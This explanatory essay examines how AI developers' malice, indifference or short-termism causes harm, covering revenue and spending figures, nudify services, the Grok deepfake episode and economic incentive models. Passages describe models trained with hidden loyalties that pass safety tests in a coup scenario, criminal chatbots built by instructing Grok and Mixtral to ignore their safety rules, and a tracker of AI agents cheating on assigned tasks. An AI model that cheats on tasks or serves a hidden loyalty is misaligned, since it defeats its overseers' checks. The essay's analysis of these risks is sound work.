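# AI developers who are malicious, indifferent or short-sighted: how their incentives cause harm

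## Who builds and deploys AI, and what pays for it

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and companies also decide where most of those systems are used. Some of the harm AI does to society starts with them. Criminals can misuse a sound product and engineers can make honest mistakes, but a firm can also release something it has good reason to think will hurt people. It may do so because the release is profitable, because a rival is about to do the same, or because nobody in charge cares. People who study the industry disagree about which explanation matters most, and the disagreement matters in practice because a remedy for one problem does little for another.

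A *developer* is a firm that trains an AI model and decides how it behaves and when to release it. (A model is a program that learns its abilities from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by hand.) OpenAI, which makes the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a developer. A *deployer*, or operator, uses an AI system to deal with customers, staff or the public, whether or not it built the model. A dental practice that has an AI voice answer the phone and book appointments is a deployer. The dentist may not know how the model works, but chose to have patients talk to a machine and chose what it may tell them. Some firms are both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. When the developer and deployer are separate companies, each can blame the other if someone is harmed.

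### One release, four explanations

Here, a "bad actor" is a firm that acts with malice, meaning it intends harm or intends a use that plainly entails it. Indifference means knowing that harm is likely, or choosing not to find out, and giving it little or no weight. Short-termism means giving up greater value later, including value to the firm itself, for results that show soon.

Suppose a firm has built a tool that can copy anyone's voice from a thirty-second recording. Its engineers have designed a safeguard that requires the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before the tool will copy their voice, so that nobody can clone a stranger's voice from a stolen clip. The safeguard needs another four months of work, and the firm launches without it. Within weeks, fraudsters are phoning pensioners in their grandchildren's voices and asking for money.

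The firm is malicious if its best customers are fraud gangs and its sales team promised them there would be no safeguard, even if nobody at the firm wishes pensioners ill. It is indifferent if the head of product never opened an employee's memo about fraud because pensioners don't buy voice tools, or if it cancelled the study that would have measured the fraud. It is short-sighted if the head of product read the memo and agreed that a scandal would cost the company more within three years than a delay would, but launched anyway because the next round of funding depended on this quarter's user numbers.

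In another version, the managers care about the pensioners and think beyond the current quarter, but two rivals already sell voice tools with no safeguard. The managers expect that if they delay their launch to add one, their customers will leave for good, the pensioners will lose the same money, and the only firm that wanted a safeguard will go out of business. They may be mistaken or flattering themselves. To pensioners and most journalists, this launch looks the same as the others.

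They call for different remedies, though. Criminal law suits the firm that supplies fraud gangs. An indifferent firm will take fraud into account if victims can recover their losses from the firm, and a legal duty to test removes the advantage of not looking. Managers focused on quarterly results already know that the launch will hurt their company, so pay that arrives years later, or investors who are willing to wait, might change their decision. A firm under pressure from rivals needs a rule that binds the rivals too. Replacing the chief executive could help against malice and perhaps against indifference, but under competitive pressure the successor would face the same two rivals.

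Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. A manager who fears a rival has an extra motive for leaving the memo unopened. People seldom state such motives publicly, so outsiders mostly have to infer them from internal documents, how the firm pays its managers, and what it does once competitive pressure eases.

### Who bears the cost, and whom managers serve

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who are not party to a firm's deals and that the firm does not pay. Suppose finishing the voice tool's safeguard would cost the firm $2 million in lost sales. Without the safeguard, pensioners would lose $30 million, and the firm expects to pay back $1 million of that in legal settlements. The remaining $29 million is an externality. Society would gain from the safeguard, which prevents a $30 million loss for $2 million, but the firm would be spending $2 million to save $1 million.

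Even a firm that planned fifty years ahead would leave the safeguard out, because the $29 million never appears in its accounts. But if the scandal drove away $5 million of business in the third year, the safeguard would save the firm $6 million for an outlay of $2 million, and only a short-sighted firm would skip it. Calling a harmful decision "short-termism" therefore implies that the harm would eventually have hurt the firm itself, and often nobody has checked whether that is true.

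A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else. A trustee who looks after an orphan's inheritance has one, and may not lend the money to a cousin on favourable terms. Company directors owe one to the company and its shareholders. They do not owe one to the pensioners, who may still have protection under other laws, such as those against fraud or negligence.

Some companies choose to be public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of affected people along with shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival, is one of them. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing made with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced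 AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has also added an unusual voting structure meant to protect that purpose.

Even a clear duty leaves the *principal-agent problem*, in which someone (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests. For an estate agent on a 2% commission, holding out another month might raise the price of a house by £10,000, but £9,800 of that would go to the owner and only £200 to the agent, who would rather sell today. Company managers are likewise agents for shareholders. A head of product who launches early to hit a bonus target may be taking money from shareholders as well as exposing pensioners to fraud. The mismatch can also make a product safer, as when a manager with a conscience spends investors' money on a safeguard they would not have paid for. Users can face the same problem when they ask a chatbot which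 laptop to buy, because they are treating it as an adviser while the firm behind it may be taking money from a laptop seller.

### Where the revenue comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of income as advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, and usage-based APIs. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, and the customer pays for the amount of work the model does. Most people who use ChatGPT use only the consumer products. The company says it has more than a billion weekly users, many of them on a free version that advertising helps fund.

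Advertising is the newest of the four. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). By the end of August, adverts were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. In early December the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). An annualised rate projects recent sales over twelve months, so a shopping holiday inflates it. Even $3 billion would be only about 6% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue at the end of September, which was $50 billion. Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers.

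Anthropic depends even more on business customers. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview that predates the company's public filing, the analyst said they provided roughly 80% of revenue and that more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year as of April. He described the income as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Customers who pay by use can cut back or move to a competitor at short notice, which benefits them and puts pressure on the seller. Price competition is already affecting revenue. Anthropic reported that price reductions and discounts lowered it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

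Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are a smaller business. They offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, and earn money from subscriptions and other payments by returning users. Business customers usually want a task finished, but a companion app has no task to finish, so its income depends on users wanting to keep talking. This is also partly true of chatbots funded by advertising.

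### Why AI takes so much capital

AI is expensive both to develop and to run, whereas ordinary software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months before anyone has paid for the result, and every answer the finished model gives uses more computing. A developer therefore has to secure data centres, chips and electricity years ahead, based on a guess about future demand.

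Myers West told a US Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. These companies used to fund data centres largely from their other businesses, but now they also borrow. Big technology firms issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected AI-related debt to pass $500 billion in 2026. Google, for example, announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

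OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the results in Anthropic's own securities filing. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from journalists who have seen investor documents or spoken to people who have. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects those figures.

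| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating result | $567 million loss | reported only in adjusted form |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit (15% of revenue) | $10.9 billion loss (109% of revenue) |

Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the revenue gap between them looks wider than it is. "Adjusted" results leave out some expenses, chiefly shares given to staff as pay. OpenAI's staff shares came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Adding that back gives a loss of about $13.5 billion, the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's $567 million.

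Anthropic's loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed computing power it had rented on short contracts, at much higher prices than its long-term deals. It also booked $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations, and would have shown a profit without those charges. The much larger net loss for the quarter, $23.3 billion, is mostly an accounting loss, because the company had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose as the shares gained value.

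The financial pressure on Anthropic comes from its spending commitments rather than a shortage of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated before the third-quarter accounts came out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Commitments of that size make sense only if sales keep multiplying. OpenAI's deals with chipmakers and data-centre owners total more than $1 trillion, according to the press count that Myers West cited, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. That total is based on announcements, some of them loosely worded, so it is less reliable than a figure in a securities filing.

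Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in testimony that the public carries much of the risk in this spending. Several of the deals are circular. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI as part of an agreement under which OpenAI would install Nvidia's systems. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, the failure could spread to suppliers who have similar arrangements with one another. The losses would be an externality mainly where they fall on people who did not choose the risk, such as a small manufacturer who pays more to borrow because data centres have taken up the available credit, or taxpayers if a government rescues the lenders. Investors and lenders who back AI firms have chosen the risk and expect a return for it. Her testimony makes the danger plausible, but the size of the public's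 share would depend on a crash that has not happened.

### Which firms the public can buy into

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June and raised $75 billion. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company have traded publicly for years.

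OpenAI is still private. It has put off any listing until 2027 and in November was raising money from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and its shareholders can sell on any trading day. OpenAI does not have to publish quarterly results, but it may face more of the pressure that listed companies do than its private status suggests. On 10 November, its executives held a call to take investors through the quarter's numbers.

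## The view that the people in charge are the problem

On one view of AI harm, what matters most is who runs the big developers and what checks they face. These companies raise money from similar investors and sell to many of the same customers, but different people run them. Rivals and investors put pressure on every firm, but a person still decides whether to launch, and some people would refuse a launch that others would approve. Some of the people in charge also have few checks on what they do. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot overrule him.

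The view is easiest to defend for products whose main use is to hurt people.

### Products made to do harm

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman, into a realistic fake nude. In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) reviewed 85 of these websites with the researcher Santiago Lakatos and estimated that together they earn up to $36 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every five hours in the third quarter of 2026, but the harm is out of proportion to the money. In a Save the Children survey that Mantzarlis cites, one in five young people in Spain said someone had targeted them with a fake nude when they were minors.

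The sites' main defence is a tick-box or pop-up in which the user confirms that the person in the photograph has consented. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented person. None refused it because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude for free. A test with an invented person could not show how a site would treat a photograph of someone who had objected, but the operator cannot tell from a tick-box who has objected. Many of the sites also turn the photograph into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts. Selling such a service is malicious even if the owners wish no one ill.

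Phone app developers are a more mixed group. In *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, describes opening app-store accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and finding 135 apps that could undress people or put them into sexual videos. The apps have had 5.5 billion downloads and earned $3.9 billion, but those totals cover every use of the apps, some of which are general photo and video editors. The group also counted face-swapping apps that would put a clothed woman's face onto a nude picture the testers supplied. Some of those developers may never have thought about this use. Others plan it. Apple complains of developers who add undressing features after its reviewers have approved the app.

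Enforcement has closed few of these services. An EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the agreed text covers systems sold to make such images and those sold without reasonable measures to prevent them, so a careless maker can break the law as well as a malicious one. On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited sites from Germany and Italy, and the tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

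One day is too short to judge a law, but the fines are already large enough, since €35 million is roughly what all 85 sites in the 2025 study earned in a year. The difficulty is finding somebody to fine. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) looked for sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament and concluded that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, whereas the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

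American authorities have mostly sent warning letters. In May 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, warned 12 nudify companies that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It objected that the companies gave victims no way to request the removal of images, a problem a company could fix by adding a form while continuing to make fake nudes. The FTC also told the recipients that the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. Manhattan prosecutors went further in September and seized 12 websites under a court order. Those sites carried sexual fakes of 1,200 people, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), but they sold finished images rather than the tools to make them.

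Pressure on the nudifiers' suppliers may work better. The suppliers are large, respectable firms that are easy to find, and a malicious trade of this size needs a good deal of indifference from them to keep going. In the 2025 sample, Mantzarlis found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps in July 2026, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. In October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, Apple tightened its rules on such apps, and Google suspended some of the apps the group had found. Neither company wants to sell undressing software, and both had already banned it, but they had not looked very hard for it.

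Models sold for fraud depend on other firms in the same way. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum began advertising WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual refusals. Daniel Kelley, writing for the security firm SlashNext, asked it for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a false invoice, and got a persuasive one. The seller of a competing product, FraudGPT, charged from $200 a month and claimed more than 3,000 sales, which would come to at least $600,000. Nobody has audited the sales figure, which comes from a criminal's advertising. WormGPT's maker shut it down within months, after the journalist Brian Krebs named him. In 2025 researchers at Cato Networks examined two newer versions sold under the same name and found that they were xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral with added instructions to ignore their safety rules.

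### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is harder to judge, because it is a general-purpose chatbot from a major developer. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok. In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owned at the time, made it easy for users to have Grok alter other people's posted photographs. A user typed a short request, and the altered picture could appear publicly under the original. Many users asked Grok to show women in bikinis or less, and some did the same with pictures of children.

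Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok made 23,000 or more sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's pictures over 11 days and estimated about 3 million sexualised images in all. The 23,000 figure covers pictures that appeared to show children, and no court has ruled on them. Even if it were ten times too high, Grok would have made about 200 such pictures a day.

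xAI had reason to expect trouble. In August 2025 it had released a "spicy" setting for its video generator, and Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that the setting gave her a topless video of Taylor Swift although she had not asked for nudity. Under EU law X must assess the risks its service creates, and it had filed three annual reports by the time Vergnolle reviewed them. None mentioned Grok as a risk. One described the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She also relays a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

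In X's first public response, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January X limited image-making in replies to paying subscribers, who could still make abusive images. On 14 January, about three weeks after the feature appeared, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. But Reuters reporters later got sexualised pictures out of Grok even after telling it that the subjects had not consented, and in June International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit fakes still on the platform.

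No regulator has yet ruled. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and can fine it up to 10% of worldwide revenue. By mid-October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), and Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The European Commission's investigation is also open. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. In California, a group of women are suing xAI over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and a judge has let them use pseudonyms, as Law360 reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. That ruling was procedural and did not decide any of their claims.

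Haste may explain the launch, since Google and OpenAI had both released better image editors in the preceding weeks and a firm hurrying to match them could have skipped a test. It does not explain the next three weeks, when everybody at X could see what users were making and the company's first restriction was a paywall. Malice is so far only an allegation. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, but no court has tested that suspicion. Indifference fits the public record best, because the firm had a published warning, kept almost no one working on the problem (if the Post's documents are right), and left Grok out of the reports in which it was supposed to look for dangers. xAI's internal messages, if a court obtains them, could still change that judgement in either direction.

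### Using AI to seize power

The most serious version of the view concerns leaders who want to seize power, not just earn revenue. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could take over a state, even an established democracy, using AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

One argument for this view starts from the fact that a would-be dictator needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and any of them may refuse. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials, and their refusal would then no longer stop a would-be dictator.

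The danger then depends on whom the AI obeys. A leader might openly commission systems that obey only him, such as military robots that take commands only from the president's office. Someone who works for a developer might train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally for every other user and passes its safety tests. If developers use that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could spread to its successors without further human help.

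A third route is exclusive access to powerful AI, which doesn't require the model to be disloyal. If a developer's AI sped up the developer's own research enough to put it far ahead of everyone else, its chief executive could set the equivalent of many thousands of expert hackers and strategists to work on a plan that no employee ever sees. Someone in that position would then have to decide to try it. Davidson and colleagues do not accuse any current leader of planning this. Their argument assumes only that one of the few people who might hold such power would be tempted.

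When applied to a company's leaders, the argument's weakest premise is that they would have an exclusive lead in AI. They have no army, so their AI would have to overpower a state that has one, as well as any AI that the state and rival developers have. Several firms now sell models of similar ability, but this is only partly reassuring because the lead that matters is in unreleased models, which outsiders cannot easily compare. The argument is stronger for heads of state, who already command troops and so need much less of an advantage. Anyone who tried to seize power this way would also have to trust the AI to obey, which researchers do not yet know how to guarantee.

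Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most dangerous abilities among several institutions. These measures don't depend on picking a trustworthy leader, because they would constrain good and bad chief executives equally. That makes sense when outsiders cannot tell which they have.

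### Labs founded on distrust

Several AI founders instead trusted themselves to lead AI development. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, "it seems like it would be good for someone other than Google" to build it first. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2017 two of their co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI "dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. They then cited the same fear as a reason not to give Musk the control over OpenAI that he wanted.

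The pattern repeated at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei has since argued that the leaders of an AI company must have sincere motives. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after accusing OpenAI of betraying its purpose. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after the 2023 dispute over Altman's removal from OpenAI.

The founders reason, roughly, that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, that the people now building it cannot be trusted with it, and that someone better should therefore get there first. This gives anyone who is confident in their own motives a reason to start a lab and keep it at the frontier, since a careful lab that is three years behind has little influence over how the technology turns out. But staying at the frontier takes the same speed and billions of dollars that made the other labs frightening. Each new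 lab also adds a rival for the existing labs to worry about and another leader for the next founder to distrust.

The reasoning could still be right in a particular case. A new lab may adopt a precaution that the others copy, or employ researchers who would otherwise have worked for someone reckless. Outsiders can check claims like those, but a founder's sincerity is much harder to check. Every one of these founders professed it, and they cannot all have been right that they were the safest people to build AI. Musk presented xAI as the safer way to build AI, and about two and a half years later its chatbot was editing photos of strangers to undress them when users asked.

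### Different conduct in the same market

If the character of a firm's leaders decides the outcome, firms under similar pressure should behave differently, and they do. Outside graders give the main developers widely different marks for safety. The Grok episode also supports this view, though less clearly than it first appears. In December 2025 Reece Rogers reported in WIRED that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, so those firms' safeguards had failed too. But neither firm had connected its image editor to a public feed where the result could appear beneath the victim's own post. xAI's leaders chose to do that without being forced to by any competitor.

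However, firms differ in their businesses as well as their leaders. xAI had a social network to fill, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which may drop a supplier after a scandal. A cautious person in charge of X might have behaved worse than the same person in charge of Anthropic.

Comparing one firm's products holds the leaders constant. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records, among other things, how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on assigned work. The rates below cover 25 scenarios.

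| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok's result is a poor measure of Musk's character. The same executives are responsible for both of Google's models, yet one did far better than Grok on this test and the other did worse. The gap between the two Google models, almost 55 percentage points, is wider than the gap between OpenAI's model and Grok. Cheating on an assigned task is also a different fault from undressing a stranger, and a firm could prevent one well and the other poorly.

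Flash belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models and has an earlier version number than Neon, the other Google model, so it may have had less or older safety training. Someone at Google still judged it fit to sell, and the company's leaders are responsible for that decision. But if Google held back on safety training because a cheap model earns too little to pay for it, a more scrupulous executive would have faced the same financial constraint.

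## The view that profit and short horizons are the problem

Many critics of the industry think financial constraints like that one explain more than anyone's character. In their view, a company full of decent people will still cause harm when harm is profitable, and a new chief executive will change little. In *What actually determines AI's impact on humanity?*, Arnett (2026) examined who funds, governs and buys from companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. He concluded that many of the AI risks people fear most can arise without negligence or malice, because companies are responding rationally to a system that rewards speed and size.

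A hypothetical company, founded by a former teacher, sells families an AI maths tutor that makes pupils work through each problem. An analyst notices that pupils who get stuck tend to cancel. A designer adds a button that shows the full answer, which she sees as a kindness to children who are upset over their homework late in the evening. The sales team finds that parents like a tutor that ends arguments about homework. Cancellations fall and everyone involved gets a good performance review, but thousands of children learn less maths than they would have done, which nobody at the company wanted.

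### Hinton's charge and the critique of growth

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), a version of which first ran in August 2025, quotes him as saying that for the companies' owners, "what's driving the research is short-term profits". He added that researchers mostly follow their curiosity to the next problem, such as how to make a computer generate a convincing video, and don't start by asking what will become of humanity. In November 2026, according to International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026), he said that leading AI executives understand the dangers but put profits first.

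He had earlier accused the owners of short-termism, but now he accused executives of indifference. An executive can plan very far ahead and still be indifferent to harm that other people will suffer.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the whole economy rather than the owners. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems behave as people intend and in line with human values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy built around endless growth is itself out of line with human wellbeing and the planet's limits, so AI built within it is unlikely to be better aligned. They say that competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety, and that a superintelligent AI trained to pursue growth might treat people as a resource to use up. They would cap data centres' energy use and turn the main labs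 into non-profits, and they see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

The owners' goals affect which products a firm builds, how long it tests them and whom it sells them to, and that is enough to support much of the case. But a firm that pursues growth does not necessarily train its models to pursue growth, so that part of the argument needs more support. The proposed remedies are also less certain than the diagnosis. Soviet planners had no shareholders, but they diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that the planners were pursuing output, which supports their point about growth. But a non-profit lab can pursue growth too, so changing a lab's legal form would not be enough.

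### Short sight or unpaid harm

Suppose the answer button earns the tutoring company $40 million this year from families who would otherwise have cancelled. Five years from now, the pupils who relied on it will be worse at maths and will lose $120 million through lower wages and the price of remedial courses. The company will pay only part of that, through lawsuits and lost customers, because few families will connect a poor exam result with the button.

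If the company expects to pay for a quarter of the harm, its expected bill is $30 million. It keeps the button, and would do so even if it valued a dollar in five years as much as a dollar today. Most companies value the later dollar less, because money they have now can earn a return. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year values a dollar due in five years at about 62 cents today.

| Share of the harm the company pays | Bill in five years | Same bill discounted at 10% a year | Patient company | Discounting company |
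|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $30 million | $18.6 million | keeps the button | keeps the button |
| 45% | $54 million | $33.5 million | removes it | keeps the button |
| 60% | $72 million | $44.7 million | removes it | removes it |

The patient company removes the button once it has to pay for more than a third of the harm, while the discounting company removes it only above about 54%. Between those two shares, the harm happens because the company has a short horizon. Below a third, even a patient company keeps the button, so only making the company pay for a larger share would help.

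If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would keep the button only at a discount rate of about 25% a year or more. Some people do discount the future that steeply. A start-up with eight months of cash left has little reason to worry about a bill due in five years. The same is true of a manager who expects to be in another job by then.

### Inflating earnings that fool nobody

Paying managers in shares does not always cure short horizons. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who care about the share price can end up sacrificing the company's future to improve this year's earnings, even when investors are not fooled. The case for share pay is that a share price reflects all the profits investors expect, so such a sacrifice should only lower the price, provided investors see what is going on. The economist Michael Jensen argued along these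 lines in the 1980s.

In Stein's model, investors see a company's earnings but not everything that went into them, and they use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. The manager can raise this year's earnings by reducing next year's by a larger amount, for instance by cutting customer support that would have kept clients loyal. She cares about the long run but also about today's share price, perhaps because the company needs to sell new shares or because a takeover might force her to sell her own.

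Suppose the founder of the tutoring company owns all of it and is about to sell a tenth to investors who require a return of 10% a year. Each extra dollar of earnings this year leads them to expect 20 cents more in every later year, which makes the company worth $2 more to them. If the founder brings a dollar of earnings forward, she receives that dollar, plus 20 cents from the higher price of the tenth she sells, and bears only nine-tenths of next year's loss. Under Stein's formula, she will give up as much as $1.47 of next year's earnings to show one more dollar now. Without the sale, she would give up at most $1.10, which is a dollar plus the 10% return.

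The investors can work this out. They estimate how much a founder in her position will inflate the figures and deduct it before making their forecast, so she gains nothing by inflating them. But she would be worse off if she stopped. The investors couldn't tell that her earnings were now honest, so they would deduct the usual amount anyway and undervalue her company. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would do better if she reported honestly and they believed her, but once they believed her, she would have a reason to inflate the figures again.

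This happens only with spending that outsiders cannot identify. A new data centre appears in the accounts, and investors would notice if the company cancelled it. The cost of an extra month of testing, or of a team that reads complaints from worried parents, is hidden in general running costs. The AI industry's record spending on data centres is therefore weak evidence that its managers take a long view, because managers in Stein's model would protect that kind of investment while cutting the testing. His argument covers only testing that would eventually have paid for itself. Companies skip testing that benefits only strangers because they don't pay for the harm it would prevent. Stein's paper is also theoretical, so finding out how often managers behave this way requires studies of real companies.

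### Rewarding what is easy to count

Many people who shape an AI product think about their bonuses but never about the share price. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went beyond drilling and gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a state test to improve her own rating.

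Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the mathematics with a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time. She cannot measure care, such as attention to detail or helpful advice, but a job done with no care at all is worthless to her. The builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours, and careful work tires him no more than hurrying. If she pays a flat fee, he will divide those hours however she asks, because it makes no difference to him. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour he spends on care costs him money, so he spends none. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that combine a basic fee with a bonus proportional to the measured result, the best one for this job has no bonus.

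An AI company can count its subscriptions and weekly users every day, but it needs a proper study to find out whether a pupil still understands fractions a year later. If the tutoring company pays its product managers a bonus for reducing cancellations, the model predicts a feature like the answer button, even if the managers care about children as much as they did before the bonus.

Care falls to zero only because the builder can so easily move hours from one task to the other. When one task makes the other easier, a bonus can improve both. For example, an engineer who hunts for a model's wrong answers to raise its test score also removes some dangerous ones. Even under milder assumptions, though, the harder the neglected work is to measure, the weaker the bonus on the measured work should be.

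Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest for something closer to a fixed wage. An AI developer could apply this by putting its safety testers in a separate team on fixed salaries. This would help only if the testers could delay a launch that earns their colleagues a bonus.

### How a company can drift from its principles

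In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company should generally make as much money as it can within the law and ethical custom, and that shareholders who care about other things can spend their share of the profits on them. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that this works for charitable giving but often fails when the company itself does harm, because undoing damage can cost far more than avoiding it. A shareholder in the tutoring company could give her dividends to a maths charity, but the pupils would still have lost the year.

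Hart and Zingales explain why a company can abandon principles that most of its shareholders hold, a process they call *amoral drift*. In their example, scaled up here to millions, a company can make $100 million cleanly, or make $150 million and cause $60 million of pollution damage. Society is $10 million better off with the clean choice. A shareholder would vote for it if she were willing to give up more than about 83 cents of her own money to prevent a dollar of damage to strangers.

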